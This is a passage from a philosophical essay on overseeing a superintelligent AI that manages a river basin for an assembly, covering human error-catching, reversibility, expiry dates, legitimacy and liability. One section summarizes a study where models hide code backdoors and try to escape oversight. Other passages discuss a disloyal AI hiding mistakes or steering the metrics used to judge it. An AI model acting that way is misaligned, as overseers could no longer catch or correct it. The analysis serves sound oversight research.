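A better servant makes the gates less worthwhile. If fewer than one plan in forty goes wrong, the reversible version isn't worth it even for people who notice every bad decision, because 0.025 × 400 is only 10. But the size of the loss matters just as much. If one plan in a hundred goes wrong but the basin loses 4,000 when it does, the threshold for d is back at 0.25. So it's reasonable to trust a very good servant to work on pipes without a way to undo its plans, but still require one when it works on the aquifer.

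People can also see mistakes that aren't there. If the members wrongly undo a good plan with probability f, the reversible version is worth 40 + 40d − 90f. An assembly that caught half of the bad plans but also undid 12 per cent of the good ones would get 49.2, slightly less than it would get from the irreversible version.

For many plans, perhaps only the servant could notice a mistake, and d would then depend on its reports. A loyal servant would report whatever it noticed, so d might be far higher than people could manage on their own. But it can't report mistakes it can't see. Suppose it is blind to the mistakes in eight out of ten bad plans and notices 90 per cent of the rest. Then d is only 0.18. If the members spot three in ten of the plans it is blind to, d rises to 0.42 and the gates are worth building. The members only need to catch some of the mistakes the servant can't see, even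 if they are poor at checking it in general. If the servant is disloyal, its reports may add nothing to d, or may lower it by reassuring people.

### How well people catch an AI's mistakes

Nobody can measure d for a superintelligence, but researchers have often measured how well people check weaker systems. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people and an AI did a task separately and together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, which is roughly the assembly's position.

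On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread). The combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when the people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

One experiment shows both patterns. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55 per cent right, the AI alone got 73 per cent, and people who saw the AI's answer got 69 per cent. In classifying bird pictures, people alone got 81 per cent, the AI alone got 73 per cent, and together they got 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at telling when to trust it. With the hotel reviews, people must have changed more of the AI's answers from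 right to wrong than from wrong to right. Changing a right answer to a wrong one is the kind of error that f stands for.

Most of the systems in those experiments were older and simpler than today's chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same three researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) review studies of generative AI, which produces text and images. They report that people with an AI still beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations across 1,955 results from 420 papers. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with an AI fell 0.35 standard deviations short of the better of people alone and the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and did the calculations, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures could shift. But the same pattern has now appeared in two almost entirely separate sets of studies.

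The newer review also found better results where people and AI did different parts of the job. This is only a correlation, but the assembly's members would probably contribute more by deciding what to do about the graves than by checking the servant's whole plan for errors.

A superintelligence would be better than people at nearly everything, so its case resembles the hotel reviews in these results. But the results shouldn't settle the question for the assembly, because they count every error equally. By that count, someone who spoils four good decisions about pipes and stops the aquifer from turning salty has made things worse, even though they have done the basin a great service. The assembly most needs to know how often people catch rare and serious errors.

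Anthropic has tested something close to this with Claude Code, a programming agent that used to ask permission before each action unless its user had changed the settings. Users approved 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). To find out whether people were reading the requests, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Only 143 of them (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

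If the assembly noticed bad plans at the testers' rate, the reversible version would be worth 45.4, less than the irreversible one. The comparison is loose, because approving a command in a few seconds differs from living with a dam for years. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the study to defend replacing these approval requests with an automated checker. On the other hand, anyone who read the commands could see they were dangerous, while a bad water plan would probably look fine.

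The automated checker stopped 89 per cent of the same commands. It caught 800 that a tester had approved, while the testers caught 6 that it had allowed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. For current systems, the best way to raise d may be to have another AI look for bad decisions. A checker for a superintelligence would itself need to be extremely capable, and the assembly would again face the problem of shared blind spots.

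The users who approved nearly every request rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented to them, though some may only have wanted a small change. Still, people seem to look much harder at a plan for the whole job than at the fiftieth small request, which is a good reason to bring the assembly a few large questions instead of many small ones.

### From approving to watching

People who use an agent for a long time tend to stop checking each step. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20 per cent of their sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for people who had used it around ten times.

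Anthropic reads this as a change in how people supervise, from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. That seems plausible, though the figures don't show how many mistakes people missed. Many interruptions were over things that are easy to see. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, and another 17 per cent came when it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

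Claude Code also did some of the noticing itself. On the most complex tasks it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it stopped itself more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that it may not have stopped at the right moments. A loyal servant would presumably be much better at this, so the assembly would mostly notice what the servant brought to its attention.

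Watching an agent instead of approving each action works well for software because a programmer can usually restore yesterday's version of a file in seconds. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, although Claude made those classifications and couldn't see everything its users had built around it. That is still about 8,000 actions. The share would be higher in a river basin, where people can't undo construction, salt contamination or demolition by restoring an earlier version.

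### When the other side is trying to hide something

The systems in these studies mostly weren't trying to evade oversight. By contrast, in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models of different strengths play four games in which one model, the Guard, tries to catch or stop another, the Houdini. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a program and the Guard inspects it. In Mafia, a party game, the players must work out who is secretly killing them. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company. In Debate, two Houdinis argue opposite sides of a question and the Guard must judge which is right.

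Engels and colleagues measured each model's general ability with an Elo rating, the system used in chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven. The researchers then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap, allowing for a chain in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Oversight succeeds only if every check in the chain does. Even with the best number of checks, it succeeded in only 13.5 per cent of cases in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent in Wargames. The rate for Debate was 51.7 per cent, but a judge who tossed a coin would get 50. Success rates fell further as the gap grew.

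These numbers may not apply to a superintelligence. The overseers were AI models rather than people, the researchers had told the Houdinis to deceive, and the figures come from lines fitted through the results of simple games. In Backdoor Code, cleverer Houdinis won more often because more of their flaws worked, not because they hid them better. Unlike a Houdini, a servant that tries to obey would point out a flaw in its own program.

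The results matter most to an assembly that isn't sure which kind of servant it has. A superintelligence might well be much more than 400 points ahead of any human, and if it wanted to hide a mistake, d could be close to zero. The assembly would then have paid for gates in the dam that went unused, because the servant would make sure nobody saw a reason to open them.

### Going in stages

If people are bad at noticing mistakes in a plan, it may help to carry it out in stages and check the results after each one. Suppose the assembly splits the irreversible plan into ten equal stages, each with a tenth of the possible gain and a tenth of the possible loss. If the members can always recognize a bad plan after one stage, they lose 40 instead of 400, and the plan is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 40 = 86 on average, ignoring any harm from delay. If they need five stages to recognize it, the plan is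 worth 70. If they need all ten, it is worth 50, the same as without stages.

A staged price rise would work well because people react to a higher bill within months. If the assembly moved one village before moving five, it would learn a lot about what happens to people who move, although this would do little for the first village. Staging could fail completely for the aquifer. If pumping turns wells salty after thirty years, the first nine stages of a ten-year plan will all look like successes. The assembly would have to pump slowly enough for the harm to appear before it had pumped too much, and an order to end shortages within ten years doesn't leave time for that.

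The assembly could also require more permission for decisions that are harder to undo. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) suggests that research teams that include AI systems can do this by delegating routine, reversible actions widely and keeping tighter control over those that are costly, risky or hard to reverse. In the basin, the servant could adjust prices by a few per cent on its own but would need a vote before flooding any land.

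This rule is promising because people can often tell whether something is reversible even when they can't tell whether it is wise. A member who knows nothing about hydrology knows that bulldozing a graveyard is permanent. The rule also leaves the assembly with fewer decisions, so members could spend weeks on each one and be less tired than the testers were with fifty requests. It would work less well for the aquifer, where only the servant may know at what point the clay starts to pack together, though a loyal servant would tell them if it knew.

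Zheng and colleagues add that such approval becomes ceremonial unless the person giving it can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for more checks, and actually overrule the recommendation. An assembly that can't follow the evidence gains little from making the final decision, as the formula for the value of overruling a subordinate suggested. It might gain more by judging only whether it could accept the worst result, which takes less expertise than comparing every plan.

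### Expiry dates

An expiry date ends the servant's authority unless a majority votes to renew it. Without one, the servant carries on until enough members notice a problem and agree to act. An expiry date seems well suited to members who are bad at noticing mistakes, because they can remove the servant without first proving that it has made one.

But the assembly still needs some reason to refuse renewal, or it will renew out of habit, much as users click through permission requests. Suppose a bad servant comes up for renewal every five years and the assembly has a 30 per cent chance of recognising it each time. If the reviews are independent, the chance of recognising it within four reviews is about 76 per cent. But if the members miss the problem because it lies somewhere they never look, they will miss it again at each later review, and the chance stays at 30 per cent. The assembly may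 also dismiss a good servant by mistake. If the chance of that is 5 per cent at each review, it is about 19 per cent over four.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a superintelligence with a limited role in government and makes regular renewal one of the conditions. He doubts that people could judge its record, because they would have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it, and the system's own actions change the conditions they would be comparing. It could also predict which figures they would look at and influence those figures. A loyal system wouldn't do that on purpose, but people would still have no similar case without the system to compare with their own.

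Rost also expects the system's powers to grow. Legislators who see it manage water well will want to give it roads and hospitals too, and each expansion will pass by a lawful vote. In a crisis, the system may exceed its mandate, and if the result is good, people will probably approve afterwards. So a renewal vote meant for taking powers back could easily be used to add more.

An expiry date also can't undo what the servant has already done. When a one-year price increase lapses, the old price returns, but letting a pumping licence lapse only stops further damage and doesn't refill the aquifer. Permission to flood a valley might expire every five years, but the village would stay under water.

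### The six-month dictator

The Roman Republic's dictatorship is a famous example of great power with a time limit. Rost writes that in an extreme emergency the Senate could appoint a dictator with full authority for at most six months, to preserve the constitution, not change it. The classic case is Cincinnatus, who by tradition became dictator in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis within sixteen days and immediately resigned.

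According to Rost, this worked for three reasons: the dictator was only somewhat more capable than the people who appointed him, his community expected him to give the power back, and he could expect his reputation and career to suffer if he didn't. A superintelligence would not ordinarily meet any of these conditions, because it would be far more capable than the people who appointed it and might not care what others thought of it.

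Rome's history suggests that the time limit on dictators held only when other people could enforce it or the dictator was willing to obey it. Sulla became dictator without the usual limit in 82 BC, after winning a civil war, and Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Both had armies. Modern emergency powers have had a similar problem. Rost cites the political theorists Ferejohn and Pasquino, who argue that such arrangements make it easier to hand over authority than to get it back.

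A servant that tries to obey would resign on the day its term ended, like Cincinnatus, without neighbours or consequences to make it step down. Rost's conditions therefore matter less for a loyal servant than he suggests. They matter as protection in case the servant isn't loyal, and lacking that protection is a serious problem.

But the Roman arrangement had other advantages that loyalty can't provide. The Romans could tell whether the job was done by seeing whether the enemy army had gone. They knew what to go back to, because the consuls who normally governed were still in office and still knew how to govern. And six months was too short for the Romans to forget how to manage without a dictator. Three of the four conditions for reversing the dictatorship itself therefore held almost automatically, and the Romans' attachment to their ordinary constitution met the fourth. But the dictator's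 acts couldn't always be reversed, since nobody could bring back the soldiers he had lost.

The need for water, unlike a war, does not end. If the servant's term ended after six months, the basin would still need water the next morning. As with the veto, a bad fallback would push the members to renew the term, whatever they thought of the servant's record. An expiry date would be more than a formality only if the assembly kept its own equivalent of the consuls.

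One way to do that would be to leave a single valley out of the servant's plan and let human engineers run it. Like the old pumps and their trained crews, the valley would preserve a fallback, and it would also give the members something to compare the servant's record with. The comparison would be imperfect, because that valley might be drier than the rest or lose water to a dam upstream. And if the servant was as good as it seemed, the valley's people would have worse water than everyone else and would soon ask the assembly to let the servant run their valley too.

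## Does a human command make the outcome legitimate?

Suppose the assembly agrees, and the servant now manages the water in every valley. It plans a reservoir that nearly everyone thinks is a good idea, and a villager learns that she has to leave her house. She may accept that the plan is good and still ask what gives anyone the right to move her. Her question is about legitimacy, the right to rule or to make binding decisions, as distinct from the ability to decide well. In *On Estlund's democratic authority*, Enoch separates two things she might be asking, and even a brilliant plan could leave both open: whether the state may enforce its commands against her, and whether those commands give her a duty to obey.

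Many social scientists use "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that power is rightful. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses the word in this sense and argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy. Social media companies faced one even though they had made it far easier to publish. The belief matters in practice because people who think a ruling is wrongful may refuse to cooperate. But it is poor evidence of a right to rule when the ruler is very persuasive. A superintelligence might talk many villagers into accepting a plan that nobody had the right to impose.

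### Knowing best

Anyone who answers the villager by saying that the servant knows best commits what the philosopher David Estlund calls the "expert/boss fallacy". In a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan in Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund argues that being right about what the law should be doesn't entitle anyone to make it. Elsewhere he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" For example, a dietician may know exactly what a man should eat and still have no right to take away his dinner.

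In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at making them. He thinks the argument for rule by experts lacks a premise connecting knowledge with the right to rule. "Whoever knows best should rule" would supply one, but reasonable citizens could doubt that the supposed experts do know best. For Estlund, that doubt is enough to defeat the experts' claim to rule, even if it is mistaken.

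Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's standard, that a claim to expertise must be acceptable to reasonable people generally, was close to a circular defence of democracy.

Caplan's comparison has some force, since it's hard to see why a majority vote should matter if the majority's plan would poison the wells. A superintelligence could also weaken Estlund's objection. After twenty years without a failed pump, people could hardly be reasonable in doubting the servant's engineering, but they could still reasonably doubt its judgment that a reservoir justifies flooding a graveyard, because working pumps are no evidence about that. So Estlund's objection would probably still hold for choices that depend on what people value,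 but be much weaker for the rest.

### Following one's own reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz connects knowledge and authority in a subtler way. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority is justified by the service it does the people who obey it.

Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions for legitimate authority. Following the authority's commands must help a person act on the reasons she already has better than her own judgment would. The authority must base its commands on those reasons. And the matter must be one where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for herself.

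Suppose a farmer has to decide each day whether to pump. She gets it right 60 times in 100, her servant gets it right 95 times, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would disagree about 41 times, and the servant would be right in 38 of those cases. If she obeyed only when she agreed, she would still be right only 60 times. If she tossed a coin whenever they disagreed, she would be right about 77 or 78 times. To be right 95 times, she has to let the servant's instruction replace her own judgment. This is why Raz thinks a legitimate command gives people a reason not to act on the considerations the authority has already weighed, rather than just another reason to weigh alongside them.

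This test gives different answers for different people and decisions. The servant could pass it on the farmer's pumping and fail it on the villager's house, where her reasons include wanting to die where she was born. Raz's exception for matters where deciding for oneself counts more rests on the value of autonomy. As Kirby explains it, people partly create what is valuable in their own lives by choosing their projects and commitments, and even an excellent adviser can't do that for them. An assembly might claim something similar for a whole community choosing whether to remain a farming region, though Raz's argument is mainly about individuals.

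Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, points out that people may have no way to tell how much better the servant's decision must be to outweigh the value of making their own. This is a problem for Raz, who requires that people be able to know whether an authority meets his conditions for legitimacy. Placani also argues that meeting them gives a person reason only to act *as if* the authority were legitimate. That may be enough for the farmer, who can stop following the servant's advice tomorrow, but it is much less use to the villager, who will lose her house whether or not she goes along with the plan.

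On Raz's view, human command confers hardly any legitimacy on the servant's choices. According to Kirby, Raz gives consent only a small role, mostly as an expression of loyalty or identification, which can make an authority legitimate when it almost meets the conditions anyway. If the servant helps the farmer act on her own reasons, it has authority over her pumping whether or not the assembly voted for it. If it doesn't help, the assembly's order adds very little.

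### Borrowing the assembly's right

The assembly has a reply that avoids any claim that the servant should rule because it is clever:

1. The assembly has the right to rule the basin.
2. It authorised the servant to carry out its order, including the choices the order leaves open.
3. A choice that someone makes within an authorisation carries the right of whoever gave it.
4. So the servant's choices carry the assembly's right.

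Hobbes gave the third premise its classic form. In *Leviathan* he calls a representative an "actor" and the person who owns the representative's words and deeds their "author". When the actor has authority, what he does counts as the author's own act. Hobbes concludes that subjects who have authorised a sovereign own everything he does, so they can't complain that he has wronged them.

That conclusion is hard to accept, and it depends on an almost unlimited authorisation. Hobbes is stricter about ordinary agents, holding that an agreement that exceeds the agent's authority doesn't bind the person he represents. By this standard, the servant's choices carry the assembly's right as long as the assembly authorised them, and someone still has to work out which ones it authorised.

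The first premise matters because nobody can pass on a right they don't have. The basin's assembly can't authorise a reservoir that floods farms in the next country. If a faction seized the assembly building and gave the servant orders, perfect obedience wouldn't strengthen the faction's claim. The same applies to a company that writes careful rules for its own AI. Abiri discusses Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews decisions about what people may post. He argues that such procedures can improve how a company uses its power over public speech but can't justify the company having that power.

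The third premise looks sound in everyday cases. Many legislatures tell a central bank to keep inflation low and let it set interest rates. Voters don't choose the rate, and few of them think this makes it illegitimate. Rost cites the former central banker Paul Tucker, who thinks such delegation is legitimate only if the mandate is clear and limited, the agency works in the open, and explicit constraints keep it within its task. Legislators, with help from their own economists, can see whether the bank is meeting its target, and they can change its leaders.

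The river order partly resembles this, since anyone can tell whether the taps run. But a central bank pursues its target with a few familiar tools, and no reading of its mandate would let it flood a village to reduce inflation. The servant can use almost anything in the basin. If the assembly let it change only prices and pumping rates, within published limits, a central bank would be a good comparison. The wider the range of permitted methods, the harder it is to treat one vote on six words as authorisation for every act that follows.

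Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, describes a case where a mandate left too much open. Governments gave online platforms a duty to remove pirated material promptly. The platforms built systems that removed too much, because this kept their own costs and legal risks down. In Lazar's view, they were rewriting copyright law without authorisation. A servant that tries to obey has no such motive, but it could exceed its authorisation by mistake, perhaps without anyone noticing.

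### Agreeing without understanding

Lazar compares authorisation with consent. Either can make an otherwise wrong act permissible, and either is doubtful when the people giving it don't know what they are agreeing to. The assembly voted to "end water shortages within ten years" without knowing that the plan would flood the villager's valley, so on Lazar's comparison its authorisation of the flooding looks weak.

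But people often agree to things they don't fully understand. A patient's consent to heart surgery is valid if she knows roughly what the operation involves and what could go wrong, even though she can't follow how the surgeon does it. If she woke up without a kidney, she could fairly say she hadn't agreed to that, even if removing it was the best thing for her.

By this standard, the assembly authorised the servant's choice of pipe widths without understanding any of them. Whether it authorised the loss of a village depends on whether the members knew they might be voting for that. Suppose 60 of the 100 members voted for the water order, but only 45 would have if they had known it would flood a village. The order would then have had majority support even though the plan it produced might not have.

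The assembly could also knowingly authorise outcomes it can't foresee, like someone handing a friend a signed blank cheque. If the members said "do whatever it takes, including things we haven't imagined", they couldn't later claim to be surprised by what happened to the village. This makes the authorisation more honest, but the members are giving away the villager's house as well as their own money, and she may not have voted for them. I think a blank cheque is much easier to justify when the people who sign it bear the losses.

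It would be better for the order to list the kinds of act it covers and require a new vote for anything else. The servant could do most of this by pointing out, before anyone votes, that some plans would move people from their homes. A vote after the work has begun is worth less, because the members may approve the reservoir only to avoid being left with a half-built dam.

### Signing and advising

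Even an informed vote can mean very little if the members always follow the servant's recommendations. Two nineteenth-century accounts of monarchy help show what such a vote might still do.

In lectures on his *Philosophy of Right*, the German philosopher Hegel held that the monarch of a well-organised state need only say yes and "dot the i", often just signing what his ministers advise. Hegel still thought the signature mattered, because advisers can go on weighing reasons forever and someone has to end the argument and make one option the decision of the state. The monarch doesn't have to be clever to do this. For the three blocs in the basin, every plan lost to some other plan, so a signature of this kind would settle a choice that intelligence alone couldn't.

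The English journalist Walter Bagehot gave the monarch a larger role. In *The English Constitution* (1867), he wrote that the sovereign has the right to be consulted, to encourage and to warn, and that a wise king would want no other rights. Bagehot's monarch doesn't overrule ministers, but he can change their minds. He might even know more than they do, because a king who reigns for decades outlasts many ministers and remembers what happened when their ideas were tried before.

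In the basin, the servant remembers more than the assembly's members, who come and go, so they could warn it about little that it hadn't already considered. They could still tell it what the orchard means to them, and a loyal servant would listen. An assembly with Bagehot's three rights (to be consulted, to encourage and to warn) might therefore influence the plan more than one that only signs decisions, like Hegel's monarch, even though only the signature makes a decision final.

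Neither monarch is much help in defending the assembly's claim to legitimacy. No British monarch has refused a bill since 1708, and few people think this makes British laws illegitimate, because elected members of parliament pass them. The formality does no harm because the people with the better claim to rule make the decisions. In the basin, the elected assembly supplies the formality, approving plans that nobody was elected to write. Its vote can therefore confer legitimacy only if it is more than a formality.

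### Reasons that citizens can follow

The philosopher John Rawls thought that political power is legitimate only when its holders use it under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. He also thought that, at least on fundamental questions, they should justify its use with reasons other citizens could accept whatever their religion or wider view of life. He called this kind of justification public reason. A plan justified by one church's revelation fails this test, and a plan justified by reasoning no citizen can follow might fail it too.

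Lazar makes a related argument that those who govern owe people explanations, because any reasonably competent member of the community should be able to work out whether they are governing properly and have the right to govern. Lazar thinks they owe these explanations mainly to the political community, and not only to the person a decision affects, because everyone has a stake in who exercises power and how. On this view, the villager's neighbours are entitled to an explanation even if she moves out willingly.

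These explanations should show which rules the machine applied, what evidence it used, whether it treated similar cases alike, and whether a trivial change in the facts would have reversed the decision. They should also trace the decision back, person by person, to the public that authorised it. They needn't describe the machine's inner workings. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent thousands of people debt notices for supposed benefit overpayments. People could see the fault without understanding the software once they learned that it estimated debts by averaging income, a rule that should not have been applied.

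The servant could probably meet most of these demands better than any government office. It could show the villager how it valued her house and other houses, and what would have had to be different for the dam to go elsewhere. Lazar also demands that people have some access to the reasons of those who act in their name, which is harder to meet. He imagines someone who bases every decision on a horoscope and, by luck, does very well. That person seems to govern her own life less than someone who makes the same choices and knows why they are right. A community that followed good advice it didn't understand would be in a similar position, except that its success wouldn't be luck.

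Some reasoning is hidden, but people could follow it if they had access to it. Rost's example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a program that estimates whether an offender will commit more crimes. The program's maker kept the method secret, and the court required warnings about its limits. Disclosing the method would have solved that problem, but disclosure wouldn't help if no human could understand the reasoning, which is what Rost expects of a superintelligence. He argues that a superintelligence limited to reasoning people can follow would lose the advantage that made them want its help.

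This seems to overlook that an answer can be very hard to find but fairly easy to check. No member could search the trillion possible water plans, but many could confirm that the chosen plan floods one village, supplies every town in a dry year and costs less than the limit they set. Citizens may only need to know that a plan meets standards they can understand and accept, not that it is the best one. The assembly could order the servant to propose only plans it can defend in this way. If the best plan is worth 100 and the best defensible one 92 (again, invented values), giving up 8 is reasonable in order to be able to tell the villager why she has to move. If the defensible plan were worth only 30, and the difference were in lives, many people would want the best plan even if the servant couldn't defend it to them.

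Lazar considers a similar objection, about a patient who would rather have a treatment that works than one that doctors can explain. He replies that doctors can test treatments in controlled trials, and that patients have good reason to trust doctors who share their aim. Power over a community often lacks those features. He adds that people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator. The servant does share the assembly's aims, by assumption, so the remaining question is whether the assembly can test what it does. The assembly can test the servant's pipes, so it can reasonably accept pipes it doesn't understand, but it can't test a decision to flood a village by flooding some similar villages and comparing them with the rest.

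### When every check needs the same ability

Rost combines several of these worries in six tests for an imagined superintelligence with a limited role in government. He assumes that it at least tries to do its job, so the failures he finds don't come from disobedience. Four of these failures are structural, meaning they would persist however people built the system. He thinks that better institutions might fix two of them, and that the other two need political theory that doesn't exist yet.

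His system has governing authority of its own and the servant doesn't, so some of his results carry over better than others:

| Test | Rost's result | For a servant under the assembly's command |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Structural failure that needs new theory | The assembly keeps the right to decide, but citizens may be unable to follow the reasons for choices in the gaps |
| Accountability | Failure that technical progress might fix | People still have to judge explanations they may not understand |
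| Corrigibility and reversibility | Failure that technical progress might fix | The servant accepts correction by assumption, but people may not know when to correct it |
| Non-domination | Structural failure that needs new theory | The answer depends on whether the assembly really controls the servant |
| Subsidiarity (leaving decisions to the lowest level that can handle them) | Structural failure that better institutions might fix | The servant won't seek more power, but the assembly may keep giving it more |
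| Resilience | Structural failure that better institutions might fix | This carries over in full, because one system still runs everything |

Rost takes the test of non-domination from Pettit, who counts domination as a loss of freedom even under a kind master. On accountability, he follows the political scientist Mark Bovens, who asks whether an institution is open, must justify itself and can face consequences.

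Rost argues that with a superintelligence, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would all fail together, because each requires people to be able to evaluate what the system is doing. Citizens have to evaluate its reasons before they can accept them, its performance before they can hold it to account, and its decisions before they can contest them. In human institutions, one check can hold when another fails. For example, legislators can still question and replace the governor of a secretive central bank.

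A second AI that shares the servant's blind spots poses a similar problem. If three checks each miss 20 per cent of bad plans (an invented figure) and fail independently, 0.8 per cent of bad plans get past all three. If all three lack the same ability and so miss the same plans, 20 per cent do.

Someone might object that Rost's tests come from democratic theory, which already assumes that citizens can follow what their rulers do, so a superintelligence was bound to fail. Rost answers that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests. The tests can therefore distinguish between institutions, but that won't persuade someone who, like Caplan, gives more weight to knowing best. Rost's better answer to that person is that even if only good results mattered, someone would have to judge whether the results were good. That would require suitable measures, and the superintelligence might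 be the only one able to tell whether the measures were suitable.

That argument also applies to the servant, since obedience doesn't make its results easier to judge. But some limits on a servant don't depend on the ability Rost worries about. If the servant needed a vote before flooding any land, the villager could tell whether it had complied without knowing anything about reservoirs.

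## Who is accountable for what the servant decides?

Suppose the servant switches an old town in the basin to river water. The water leaves the treatment works clean, but it dissolves lead from unmapped pipes, and thirty children fall ill. The assembly ordered an end to shortages, a company built the servant, and the servant chose the river water. Even if the assembly had every right to give the order, the parents will want someone to answer for what happened.

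Bovens defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which might be a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. The consequences don't have to occur, but they must be possible; otherwise the actor is only providing information.

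Bovens also distinguishes accountability from transparency and consultation. Records can be published without any particular forum scrutinizing them, and consultation happens before a decision, whereas accountability comes after it. So a servant could publish every calculation and ask every resident's opinion without being accountable to anyone.

The parents could demand an account from the servant, its developer or the assembly:

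| | Can people see what it did? | Can it justify this to a forum? | Can a forum impose consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servant | Yes, if it keeps full records, though people may not understand them | Yes, but the forum may be unable to judge the justification | A forum can restrict or replace it, but this may not matter to it |
| Developer | Only if the law gives outsiders access to its records | It can justify its tests and safeguards, but probably not each choice | Yes, through damages, fines and prosecution |
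| Assembly | Yes, if it votes in public | It can justify the order and its limits, but not most of the choices in the gaps | Yes, voters can remove its members |

The servant could explain the decision most fully, but it is the hardest to hold accountable. Rost warns that the agent could understand its overseers much better than they understand it, reversing the usual relationship. A loyal servant wouldn't exploit this, but the forum would still have to take much of its explanation on trust. Penalties wouldn't help much either, because a servant that tries to obey doesn't need threats to be careful, and one that only pretends to obey might not fear the penalties people can impose. The people at the developer and in the assembly can lose money, jobs and liberty, but they didn't choose the river water.

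### When nobody seems to be at fault

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person could have predicted and controlled what it did. A machine that learns keeps changing after it leaves the factory, so at some point neither its maker nor its operator can predict its behaviour. Matthias thought blaming them would then be unfair, and that society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm the machines cause.

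Robert Sparrow applies a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could make bad choices. The officer who sent it didn't control what it chose. Punishing the machine makes little sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it.

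The servant wouldn't commit an atrocity against its commanders' wishes, but it could make an honest mistake, and the same argument would apply to that. Neither the assembly's members nor the developer's engineers had ever heard of the lead pipes.

They did know that the servant would make mistakes, though. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it makes an average of three serious mistakes in every 10,000 decisions. An assembly that lets it make 10,000 decisions can be about 95 per cent sure of at least one serious mistake, even if nobody can predict which decision will be wrong. If a cheap precaution, such as testing the water at people's taps, would have prevented many of these mistakes, the parents can fairly blame whoever left it out without having to show that this person foresaw the lead.

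Some harm will remain even if everyone takes reasonable care. If human engineers would have made thirty serious mistakes where the servant made three, the assembly was right to use the servant, and perhaps nobody deserves blame for the three. This is a gap in responsibility, but a less alarming one than Sparrow's, since people already accept that some accidents are nobody's fault. It still leaves open who should pay for the children's treatment.

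### Paying without being to blame

Courts have long made people pay for harm they weren't to blame for, a principle lawyers call strict liability. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), an English mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir. The water burst through old mine shafts beneath it and flooded a neighbour's mine. The owner hadn't known about the shafts, but he still had to pay, because he had chosen to collect something on his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped.

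Even under strict liability, a defendant sometimes has to pay only for damage that was foreseeable. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), solvent from a tannery had seeped into the ground and contaminated a borehole that supplied drinking water. The House of Lords decided that the tannery didn't have to pay, because nobody at the time of the spills could have foreseen that kind of damage. A superintelligence might well cause kinds of damage that nobody had thought of. The assembly could pass a law making the developer pay for harm whether or not anyone could have foreseen it.

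Employers also pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This is called vicarious liability, and older lawbooks discussed it under "master and servant." But it usually requires the employee to have committed a legal wrong, and current law doesn't treat an AI system as a person who can commit one. The assembly would have to change that or make the developer directly liable.

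Strict liability can make a developer more careful even if nobody understands the servant's decisions. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 1 per cent chance of a mistake that would cost residents $100 million, and that $500,000 of extra testing would cut that chance to 0.2 per cent. The testing prevents $800,000 of damage on average, so a developer that always has to pay for the damage will run the tests. If it pays only when victims can prove it was careless, and they manage this one time in five, the tests save it only $160,000, and it has a financial reason to skip them.

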